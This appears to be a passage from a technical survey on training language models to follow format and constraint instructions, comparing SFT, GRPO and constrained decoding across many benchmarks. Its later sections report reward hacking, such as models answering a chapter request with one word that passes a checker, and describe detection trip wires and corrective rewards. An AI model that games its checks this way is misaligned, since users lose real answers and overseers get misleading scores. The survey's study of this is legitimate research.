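| BFCL-Live (tool calls) | 24.1 | 52.7 | 70.1 | 35.7 | 64.1 | 57.0 |

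Reinforcement learning clearly gives better compliance, and both trained models scored above GPT-4o's 61.1. The accuracy results are more mixed. The 8B model kept more of its accuracy with reinforcement learning than with SFT on all four question sets, but the 3B model did so only on GSM8K. The 3B model also scored better on tool calls with SFT.

The MATH-500 row deserves particular caution because untrained Llama 3.1 8B scores 85.6, more than twice GPT-4o's 41.4. GPT-4o may have lost many correct answers to parsing errors, since mathematical notation is full of backslashes, which must be escaped in JSON. But untrained Llama 3.1 8B was much worse at escaping than GPT-4o (12.0% compared with 37.1%), so parsing errors don't explain its high score.

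Lu and colleagues also had the model write a comment about each field before filling it in. The validator ignored these comments. In short training runs on the 3B model, a plain pass/fail reward raised compliance from 28.5% to 31.2%. Compliance reached 35.6% with partial credit and 44.9% with comments but no partial credit, so a little planning evidently helped more than a finer reward.

### Filling in a form from a document

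In *Think Inside the JSON*, Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to extract data from untidy production records into a given schema. They work for MasterControl, which serves regulated manufacturers, for whom a missing field can make a record unusable. They trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 synthetic examples and then with SFT on 10,000 more, the reverse of the usual order.

On a test with about 6,500 documents, the model filled in an average of 62.4% of the fields correctly. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, averaged 41.4%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 42.9%. Stray or malformed text made up 0.3% of the small model's JSON and about 11% of the larger models'.

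This shows that specialised training can make up for a very large difference in model size. It provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because Agarwal and colleagues report no results for the same model with only SFT or only GRPO. Even the best model got more than a third of the fields wrong.

### Markdown

Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, lists and tables, is harder to check than JSON, since a document can be valid Markdown and still be badly organised. Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026), in *FMBench*, gave models a document and a layout, and asked them to reformat the document without changing its content. They trained four models on 800 examples and tested them on 300. Both scores below run up to 1 and measure similarity to a reference document:

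| Model | Score | Start | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu 1B | Content | 0.930 | 0.960 | 0.931 | 0.948 |
| | Structure | 0.954 | 0.960 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3 8B | Content | 0.935 | 0.948 | 0.935 | 0.951 |
| | Structure | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.971 |

GRPO alone barely changed the four models' scores, moving none by more than 0.0014. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO strengthens structure when it follows SFT, but adding it after SFT changed the structure score by less than 0.001 for every model and lowered it for one.

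The reward probably explains this better than any difficulty with Markdown. To score structure, another model summarises both the response and the reference, and the software compares the two summaries. A summary leaves out the nesting of a list or the columns of a table, so a response with a broken table can get nearly full marks. The starting scores were also above 0.95, which left little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing this reward with executable checks, such as checking that every row of a table has the same number of columns.

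### When the instructions describe a procedure

Formats can also apply to how a model does its work. *DARE-bench* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,300 data-science tasks built from datasets on Kaggle, a site that hosts data competitions. The model writes code, runs it and submits predictions.

In some tasks, the prompt prescribes every step, down to the random seed. The model gets 1 point if its predictions exactly match those of a reference program and 0 otherwise, so skipping a single step usually means failure. In other tasks, the model can use any method, and its score depends on how well it predicts the true values. Shu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on both kinds:

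| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed procedure, classification | 3.6 | 39.0 |
| Prescribed procedure, regression | 0.7 | 31.9 |
| Free choice of method, classification | 5.2 | 39.4 |
| Free choice of method, regression | 3.3 | 37.0 |
| Quality of predictions, successful attempts only | 54.2 | 62.6 |

With a free choice of method, most of the improvement came from more attempts producing predictions. Before training, the model often ran out of time or turns, or left out the file name when calling the tool that ran its code. The score in the last row, which excludes failed attempts, also rose by 8 points, so the predictions seem to have improved too. The size of that gain is uncertain because the successful attempts before and after training cover different tasks.

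The mix of training tasks probably matters. In a separate experiment, Shu and colleagues used SFT on the larger Qwen3 32B. Training only on tasks with a prescribed procedure raised the model's classification score on those tasks from 17.1 to 41.0, but its score fell from 30.7 to 22.4 on tasks that left the method open. Training on both kinds raised the scores to 38.6 and 43.8, respectively.

### Block the error, or train it away?

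A developer whose program keeps receiving malformed JSON can use *constrained decoding* instead of training the model. This method blocks, during generation, every token that would break a grammar or schema. With the ice-rink schema, once the model has written `"year":`, the software sets the probability of a quotation mark to zero, so the model can't write 1876 as a string. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) describes how Outlines, a popular tool, converts the format into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and looks up which tokens each state allows.

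Hu and Wu compared this with several kinds of training on Qwen3 4B. The model had to write recipes as JSON with ingredients, steps and nutritional information.

| Method | Valid JSON (%) | Correct structure (%) | Content score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.1 | 65.4 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| DPO | 88.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 90.2 |
| PPO | 91.5 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 90.4 |
| GRPO | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 | 90.6 |
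| Constrained decoding (Outlines) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 15.2 |

Only constrained decoding eliminates the errors. After GRPO, one response in 13 still didn't parse, which is too many for most software unless it can retry. GRPO's lead on content is partly due to its reward, which included overlap with the reference recipes, a measure that also makes up 40% of the content score, whereas the DPO pairs distinguished only valid from invalid JSON. The paper is also inconsistent about its baselines, since it reports results for PPO with LoRA (fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights) but later lists PPO with LoRA as a missing comparison.

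Constrained decoding doesn't always cause a sixfold slowdown. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* calls the overhead of Outlines minimal, while *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports substantial overhead even with optimised software. The overhead presumably depends on the tool, the schema and the hardware.

Constrained decoding can also change which answer the model gives. Suppose a field for a travel destination allows only "New York" and "Paris". Without the constraint, the model would write "New Delhi" 59% of the time, "Paris" 40% and "New York" 1%. Paris is much more likely than New York, but the software works one token at a time and allows "New" as a beginning. The model therefore still starts with "New" 60% of the time. The software then blocks "Delhi", so the model writes "New York" in all of those cases.

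*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula. Let α be the total probability that the model assigns to permitted tokens at a given step. Constrained decoding multiplies the probability of each permitted token by 1/α, so the probability of a complete answer is multiplied by 1/α at every step. For "New York", α is 1/60 at the second word, which turns 1% into 60%. The distortion at each step, measured as KL divergence, is −log α. It is zero if the model already puts all its probability on permitted tokens, and large if it gives them very little. *When Correct Isn't Usable* also finds that constrained decoding lowers task performance in some small models.

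The three remedies compare as follows:

| | Constrained decoding | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The format is correct, if the response finishes | None | None |
| What it needs | A formal grammar or schema | Correct example responses | A checker, and a model that sometimes succeeds |
| Main cost | Slower responses, sometimes distorted answers | Collecting the examples | Computing time for training |
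| A new schema | Works immediately | May need retraining | May need retraining |

Training can take a lot of computing time. In *Think Inside the JSON*, GRPO took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, and SFT took about three hours on one.

None of the three ensures that the values are true, although a training reward can include their accuracy. Constrained decoding is therefore the obvious choice when a schema is simple to state and changes often, and some companies, including OpenAI, already offer it. Training makes more sense when the format is hard to express as a grammar, as with subtitles that should also break in sensible places.

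### Using them together

Reinforcement learning often follows SFT, as in ReFF. In *SimTrace* (2026), which trains a model to predict what users of a website will click on, 1.99% of the JSON was still malformed after SFT. Reinforcement learning with a format reward reduced this to zero. It also made the model better at picking the right part of the page, from 40.7% to 44.3%, because the reward also gave credit for that.

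Training can also reduce the distortion from constrained decoding. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a model to work within a grammar, without any example answers. A frozen copy of a model scores each output on how likely it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Each score alone favours a different kind of degenerate output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than untrained ones with the same constrained decoding, and ran at the same speed.

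Combining reinforcement learning with constrained decoding can still fail. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared reward functions for training small models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. For Gemma 4 E2B, constrained decoding made invalid output more common, so they turned it off and gave a bonus of 5 for correct formatting, compared with at most 1 for a correct answer.

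For Qwen3 4B on hard maths problems, invalid responses remained common enough to affect accuracy, and therefore the confidence results, even with constrained decoding, a formatting bonus of 0.5, and software that repaired broken JSON. The likely cause is the limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The model had to put its reasoning inside the JSON, and constrained decoding can't supply the closing bracket if the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit. Tan and colleagues asked again for the answer and the confidence whenever a response was invalid, so that their accuracy figures would not mainly measure formatting.

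## Does the training carry over to new kinds of instruction?

Users of a model trained on word limits between 100 and 200 will also ask for 30 words, or for something the model never practised, such as a palindrome in every paragraph. They will also expect a limit they set once to hold six messages later. The training may therefore have to carry over to new values, new types of constraint and new settings. It carries over well to new values if the training range is wide enough, and only partly to new types. Results for new settings are better than one might expect, but most come from training with rubrics instead of checkers.

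### New values of a familiar constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues trained three versions of Tülu 3 8B, each with a different range of values for the slots in the templates, and tested them on IFEval. The first version used only values from outside the test range. For example, it was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, while the test limits ran from 1 to 20. The second used the test range, and the third used a wider range that included it.

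Training on numbers outside the test range consistently gave the lowest scores. Training on a wider range did about as well as training on the test range, and often better. The lower scores may be partly due to easier practice, because a limit of 30 sentences is much easier to meet than a limit of 3. Whatever the cause, widening the range takes little effort, since software picks the numbers.

### New types of constraint

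To test whether variety helps, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on the 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's templates. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, as expected, because the test uses the same templates. The IFBench score depended much less on how many they added, though they conclude that a larger and more varied set still helps.

Training with more constraints per prompt also helped, and the best IFBench score came from training with more than one. Meeting several constraints together may teach the model something general, but a prompt with six constraints also gives it more practice than a prompt with one, which could explain the gain.

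Another set of runs left out one category of constraint at a time. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or layout barely mattered, and the model still reached 89.65. This looks like transfer from the remaining categories, but even before this training, Tülu 3 was better at letter case and layout than at length and keywords.

The table below extends the earlier breakdown by type and shows where errors remain. It adds two types, letter case and layout, and a Qwen2.5 7B model that went straight from pretraining to constraint training and reasons before it answers.

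| | Tülu 3 8B before | Tülu 3 8B after | Qwen2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IFEval** | 81.1 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| Layout | 94.2 | 99.2 | 94.4 |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| **IFBench** | 25.5 | 44.6 | 53.7 |
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 | 71.1 |

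Tülu 3 improved most on word constraints, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, but it still fails about half of them. It also fails nearly two thirds of the sentence constraints, such as making each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last. It improved least on counting. The Qwen model does much better on word, sentence and counting constraints, while the gap on format is small. Qwen's overall IFBench score is lower than all four of its category scores, so it probably does badly on the groups that the breakdown omits (ratio, copy and custom).

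### How much of the gain is specific?

Measured by the share of failures removed, the training was less than half as effective on new types of constraint as on familiar ones. On IFEval, whose templates Tülu 3 had trained on, failures fell from 18.9% to 7.8%, a reduction of 59%. On IFBench, which tests new types, they fell from 74.5% to 55.4%, a reduction of 26%.

Even 26% may overstate how well the training carries over, because some of the "new" types closely resemble the training ones. IFTrain and IFBench both contain a constraint to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, in almost the same words. Another IFTrain constraint requires one palindrome, and the IFBench version requires ten. A third requires copying the text between two character positions in IFTrain, and between two word positions in IFBench. At least eight of IFBench's 58 types are this similar to a training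 type.

A high IFEval score is also weak evidence of transfer. In the comparison with DPO, GRPO scored close to the main run on IFEval but 14 points below it on IFBench.

Goldstein and colleagues tested transfer between more distant kinds of prompt. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO for 180 steps, either on IFTrain or on LIFT-Train, their own set of document-drafting tasks:

| Benchmark | Start | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
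|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |

Training on LIFT-Train added 40 points on LIFT-Bench and less than one on IFBench. Training on IFTrain added 16 points on IFBench and three on LIFT-Bench. Much of the LIFT-Bench score depends on what a document covers, which the IFTrain reward doesn't measure, so a failure to transfer compliance only partly explains the small gain there. But LIFT-Train includes constraints on language, letter case and word counts, and training on these barely raised the IFBench score. Nearly all of the gain in this experiment was specific to the family of constraints and prompts that the model trained on.

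Transfer within the LIFT family was much stronger. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on tasks with constraints on single sections, constraints on the whole response, or both. Training on single-section tasks alone raised the whole-response score from 60.4 to 80.5, about two thirds of the gain from training on both (89.6). Training on whole-response tasks alone raised the single-section score from 69.1 to 79.8, about half of the gain from training on both (91.9).

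### Starting from a base model that reasons

Pyatkin and colleagues took three *base models*, which had only been pretrained, and trained them on constraints using a prompt format that makes the model reason before it answers. They compared these with models from the same families that had already learned to follow instructions.

| Family | IFEval: from base | IFEval: from instruction-tuned | IFBench: from base | IFBench: from instruction-tuned |
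|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3 as the tuned model) | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

The base models ended up slightly worse on the familiar constraints and better on the new ones, though for OLMo 2 the difference on IFBench is only six prompts. The base models also reasoned before answering, could use up to 10,240 tokens per response instead of 2,048, and trained without a KL penalty, so these results don't show that earlier instruction tuning hinders generalization.

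Reasoning is the most likely explanation, and Pyatkin and colleagues favour it too. Writing sentences of exactly increasing length, for example, is easier with space to work them out first. In *ComplexIF*, a benchmark that places IFBench constraints in conversations, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% with no further training. *Rufus-Air* also reports larger gains from constraint training when reinforcement learning on reasoning problems comes first, especially on complex instructions.

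### Longer conversations

The multi-turn prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues used are short: as in IFBench's second mode, the user asks for a rewrite of an earlier answer. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on ordinary single prompts, on these rewriting prompts, or on a mixture:

| Training prompts | IFEval constraints: single | IFEval constraints: rewriting | IFBench constraints: single | IFBench constraints: rewriting |
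|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 89.1 | 85.2 | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Rewriting | 81.5 | 90.2 | 34.7 | 68.6 |
| Mixture | 86.6 | 89.5 | 54.8 | 72.9 |

Practice at rewriting transferred poorly to single prompts, raising the model's IFBench score only from 31.3 to 34.7. The mixture did best on IFBench in both settings. On multi-turn IFBench prompts, training on single prompts gave a higher score than multi-turn training (71.7 compared with 68.6), and the base version of the model scored 50.0 after either kind of training. These figures don't support Pyatkin and colleagues' conclusion that multi-turn training mostly helps with multi-turn IFBench prompts.

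Users in real conversations ask for more than one rewrite. Xu and colleagues spread one to three IFBench constraints over four to ten user messages and checked whether the final response met them all. The 14 models they tested succeeded on 25.1% of tasks on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 48.4%. Conversation length made no detectable difference, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. But with three constraints, most models succeeded only about a third as often as with one. Models may start to forget constraints in longer conversations, since *SEQUOR* reports that accuracy on even a single constraint falls by more than 11% between the first and last turns of 50-turn conversations.

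Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B only on single messages with 10 to 40 criteria each. Its score on the part of MultiChallenge that tests whether a model retains earlier instructions in a conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. They suggest that the difficulty may lie mainly in handling many constraints at once, in which case single prompts with many constraints should be good practice for conversations.

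That result came from one run of a small model, but Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, found the same pattern in a model with 120 billion parameters. Again, they trained only on single messages, with a language model judging whether responses met the criteria. The model's score rose from 58.3 to 66.6 on MultiChallenge (95% interval for the gain: 5.5 to 11.2 points) and from 72.3 to 76.8 on IFBench (2.4 to 6.7). Comparing responses side by side, they found that the original model often answered the latest message but dropped a condition from an earlier one, which the trained model more often kept.

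Both studies come from Surge AI, which built the training data, but others have found similar gains. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) derives its reward from the instructions themselves. It reports that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 7.3 points on MultiChallenge and 6.1 on AgentIF, which tests how well models follow instructions written for agents.

Developers can also train on conversations directly. The *Rufus-Air* team combined their 14,000 single prompts with 13,000 conversations averaging six turns. A language model generated the user's turns, adding instructions, revising them and changing the subject to make the assistant fail. Scores rose from 31.1 to 55.8 on MultiChallenge and from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench. The 24.7-point gain on MultiChallenge is about three times what Mehta and Chen got without conversations, but the *Rufus-Air* model started much lower, and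 the team reports no run on single prompts alone.

### Withdrawn instructions and system prompts

Users may also withdraw an instruction during a conversation, for example by asking for a summary in capitals and then saying that ordinary letters are fine. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on conversations in which constraints are added and withdrawn, with six of the 18 kinds of constraint absent from training. After training on single prompts, the model met 84.7% of the constraints in force, up from 79.9%, but it also obeyed withdrawn constraints 16.4% of the time, up from 13.0%.

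This was SFT on responses that had passed the checkers, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning has the same side effect. It seems likely, though, because adding DPO on pairs that differed only in meeting current constraints also made the model keep following old ones. Further SFT on conversations had raised the rate at which the model followed withdrawn constraints to 24.6%. DPO on pairs in which the rejected response mostly followed a withdrawn constraint cut that rate to 9.4%. But the resulting model scored 33.6 on the third turn of Multi-IF, where constraints only accumulate, compared with 40.0 for the original model.

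The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on conversations designed around such changes. The model has to keep a standing instruction, apply a conditional one only when its condition holds, combine a lasting constraint with one that applies to a single turn, and replace an old instruction with a new one.

Mehta and colleagues found that training on many simultaneous constraints also helped their model follow system prompts, which resemble constraints that apply throughout a conversation. The model's score on the AdvancedIF prompts that test this rose from 22.5% to 34.9%, a larger gain than on the benchmark's single-message or conversation prompts.

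IF-RLVR doesn't teach a model whether to obey the system prompt or the user when they conflict, because the software that builds its prompts deliberately avoids contradictory constraints. Developers therefore create separate data for these conflicts. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), a higher-priority message sets constraints that a program can check, such as JSON only or no emoji, and a lower-priority message contains an attempt to override them. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gives the model one text-processing task in the system prompt and a different one in the user's message, such as translating a text and summarising it. DPO on such pairs made two models more likely to follow the system prompt on four benchmarks containing kinds of conflict that were absent from the training data.

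## Do trained models neglect the request to satisfy the constraint?

Three language-model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an average quality score of 9.33 out of 10 for its answer to a plain request for an explanation. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and its quality score fell to 2.00. The response still earned full marks for compliance because the checker only counts the numbers. The constraint allowed a full explanation containing five numbers.

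*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, which reports this case, compares leading models' answers to IFBench requests with and without the constraints. All the models answered well without the constraints and less well with them. Quality fell most for the models that complied with the constraints most often. But these models differ in many other ways, so the pattern doesn't show that training with checkers causes the neglect. Comparing the same model before and after training is a better test.

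### Before and after training

Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score responses from before and after IF-RLVR, without showing it the constraints. On both IFEval and IFBench, the trained model met more constraints, but the original model's answers got higher scores. In one of their examples, the request is to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The constraints require at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, five uses of the word "interview" and four other keywords. The model's response only repeats those five keywords in bold.

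IF-RLVR also made Tülu 3 8B worse at ordinary requests. Its score on AlpacaEval, which doesn't test such constraints, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, erasing more than half of the gain from preference training.

The same thing seems to have happened in published models. The Allen Institute released three Olmo 3 models in versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version has higher compliance on IFBench and lower response quality. *Olmo 3* gives separate figures for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, including a version that trained for about three times as long:

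| Olmo 3 32B Think | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| After preference training | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| After 2,300 steps | 68.1 | 69.1 |

By the end, the model had lost its entire AlpacaEval gain from preference training. The loss is surprising because a fifth of the prompts in this stage were chat prompts, with rewards from a language-model judge. But the 7B reasoning model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly during the same stage, so the loss isn't inevitable. Constraints made up only about 29% of the prompts, so the maths or code training could also have contributed to the fall.

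A cleaner test comes from five runs that trained on constraints alone. The team behind *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking* used Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They trained each on 95,373 of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts with GRPO and a small KL penalty (β = 0.001). Average compliance on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while average quality, as scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five runs. These are three of the team's examples, with quality scores in brackets:

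| Request | Constraint | Before training | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a Python function does | No word more than five times | A three-sentence explanation; complies (7) | "config"; complies (1) |
| Define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads | A list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points | Four definitions; doesn't comply (5) | The four words with the right separators; complies (1) |
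| Explain relativistic speed | An emoji after every sentence | Eleven sentences (5) | Two sentences, the second being "Every sentence ends with an emoji." (2) |

Goldstein and colleagues saw responses shrink in the same way when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain. The median response to held-out prompts fell from 114 words at the start to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 80% of the full reward. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and got the full reward.

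This is *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The chemistry programs that compiled but did not follow the instructions are another example.

### Is the constraint to blame?

Perhaps hard constraints force worse answers. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, another of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, can use "add" only once. If so, some loss of quality is unavoidable when a model does what the user asked.

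The average fall in quality from 4.51 to 2.96 probably overstates the neglect, because these studies show the judge the request but not the constraint. A response that obeys the constraint can therefore look strange. At least two of IFBench's 58 constraint types require the model not to answer the request. For example, one requires it to output only a given sentence and ignore everything else. A model that learns to obey such constraints will lose quality points for it.

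*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* offers a way to separate the two explanations. Where a model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. Some of that drop could have been unavoidable in meeting the constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points where the model passed both times. The original model had already met the constraint in those cases, so the constraint can't have forced the later response to be worse. The code explanation that shrank to "config" is one of these cases.

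The reply therefore explains only part of the fall. Training also caused the largest fall on word constraints, which the original models followed least and where compliance improved most. Responses to these prompts became much shorter, which suggests that the models complied by leaving out content.

All these quality scores come from language models, and neither study reports human ratings. Such judges often favour longer responses, which could exaggerate a fall in quality when responses shrink. The instructions are also slightly confused, since the judge must rate how well a response meets constraints without seeing them. Still, the collapse in length can be measured without a judge, and the one-word answer "China" clearly fails a request for a chapter. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its exact size is less certain.

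### Why training makes passing answers worse

The exact optimum for a pass/fail reward, derived earlier, leaves the relative probabilities of passing responses unchanged. If training reached that optimum, a model's passing answers to a prompt would be as good on average as they were before training. The explanation below for why they get worse is based on reasoning, not experiments.

The derivation lets the probability of every response change separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so it learns general behaviors, some more easily than others. Suppose that each word has a 1% chance of breaking a constraint. A 150-word answer then passes 22% of the time and a 20-word answer 82% of the time. The checker would not favor short answers if the model could also learn to write long ones that always comply. But that is harder to learn than stopping early, which works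 for many kinds of constraint. The model may therefore learn to shorten its answers long before it learns to make long ones comply. Once its short answers pass, the checker does not reward it for making them longer again.

How an implementation averages the loss can strengthen this tendency. Some versions of GRPO average over the tokens of each response separately, so a token in a 20-token passing response counts ten times as much as a token in a 200-token passing response. *Olmo 3* instead averages over all the tokens in a batch to avoid a length bias.

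The training prompts may also directly teach models to neglect the request. Three of the 29 IFTrain constraint types tell the model to copy a text instead of answering or following it. Ignoring the request is correct for these constraints, but the model could carry the habit over to prompts where it isn't.

### Paying for a good answer

If the checker gives no reward for answering the request, the obvious remedy is to add one. Pyatkin and colleagues used the reward model from Tülu 3. With V as the checker's reward and S as the reward model's score, the final reward F is

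F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. For a prompt with one constraint, where V is 1 or 0, an answer that complies earns 2 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor, and an answer that doesn't comply earns 0. With these rewards, as in RLHF, GRPO can also learn from groups in which every response complies.

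| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After training with checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After training with checkers and the bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The bonus restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Part of the difference may come from the training set-up, since the run with the bonus used 8 samples per prompt instead of 16 and stopped after 1,100 steps. The bonus rule may also weaken the incentive to meet the constraints. On a prompt with several constraints, a response qualifies for the bonus by meeting only one, and the bonus can add as much reward as meeting another constraint, or more.

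Replacing the checkers with a general reward model wouldn't solve the problem. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) tried this with Skywork-Reward-V2 and found only marginal gains in instruction following.

### Checking the intent

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes quality a condition of the reward instead of a bonus. A language model identifies what the user wants and judges whether the response provides it. The reward is 1 if the response passes this intent check and meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise. As in VERIF, code checks some constraints and a language model checks the others.

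Because this reward is all-or-nothing, the choice of prompts matters. Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B attempt each prompt eight times and kept the prompts it passed one to four times. They added constraints to prompts that were too easy. Further filtering left 3,625 prompts for training.

They also built a separate test for reward hacking, using prompts they call trip wires. One prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A model that returns "<<title>>" passes the format check without writing a title. Other trip wires detect lists of dummy entries, pointless repetition and section markers with nothing under them. The hack rate is the share of these prompts on which the response matches a known trick. The trip wires never affect the reward, so the model can't learn to avoid them.

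Training with only code checks raised the hack rate to as much as 66%. Guo and colleagues report that the intent check cut the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%, and that a 7-billion-parameter judge worked almost as well as a 32-billion-parameter one. The check also made compliance improve less, with Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score rising from 72.6 to 83.7 with the intent check and to 90.0 without it.

A low hack rate is only partly reassuring, because the trip wires detect only a few known tricks. A model that answers a request for a chapter with "China" might not trigger any of them. On FollowBench, the same 7B model's score rose from 60.7% to 73.3% on format instructions but fell from 57.6% to 48.8% on content instructions. The 32B model improved on both.

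### Putting content in the constraints

The bonus and the intent check judge the whole response. In LIFT-Train, Goldstein and colleagues instead turn parts of the request into separate constraints, as in LIFT-Bench, so a response can't earn the full reward by meeting the format requirements alone.

Goldstein and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 7B model on LIFT-Train, and its median response stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. No response under 30 words scored 80% or more at any point. This comparison favors LIFT-Train, because its prompts call for documents with several sections, which lead to long responses. So they also trained on a version without outlines, with prompts much like IFTrain's but with content still part of the reward. Responses didn't collapse there either, although the topics still differed from IFTrain's.

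The effect on other benchmarks was small. On AdvancedIF, the model scored 39.2 before training, 37.4 after IFTrain and 40.1 after LIFT-Train. On ComplexBench, whose prompts combine constraints in more complicated ways, the corresponding scores were 32.4, 31.6 and 32.7. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are too small to prove much without repeated runs.

Goldstein and colleagues also say that a response with perfect formatting but no meaningful document would score close to zero. That seems too strong, since their tasks have about as many constraints that code can check as constraints on content. If each counts equally, a response that meets only the code-checkable constraints could earn nearly half the reward. LIFT-Train reduces the reward for hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

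### CALIF: keeping the answer likely

The method in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* needs no judge during training. It is called CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following) and starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response meets the constraint, which a checker tests. The second is how likely the response would be if the user had made only the request, and IF-RLVR leaves this out of the reward. "China" meets the constraint on repeated words, but it's a very unlikely reply to a request for a chapter. The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

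CALIF estimates the missing factor with the model as it was before training, π₀. It shows this model the request without the constraint and computes the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

ℓ(y) = (1/n) Σ log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens. In the example about relativistic speed, the original eleven-sentence answer scores −1.25 and the two-sentence one −5.05. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 29% and 0.6%.

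The simplest remedy is to add a bonus that grows with ℓ, but the model learned to exploit this bonus by repeating itself, because repeated text is very easy to predict. Qwen3 1.7B's responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality fell even lower than with the checker alone.

CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest one. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one without it. Their scores, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the range. If v is the share of constraints that a new response meets, the reward is:

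| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | v |
| Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | v + 0.1 if v > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

A response in the middle range fits the request at least as well as the original model's attempt under the constraint. One above the range is more predictable than a normal answer, which suggests repetition. (If ℓ₀ happens to be higher than ℓ₁, there is no middle range and no bonus.) The results for Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning show that both limits matter:

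| Training | Compliance | Quality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker plus a bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

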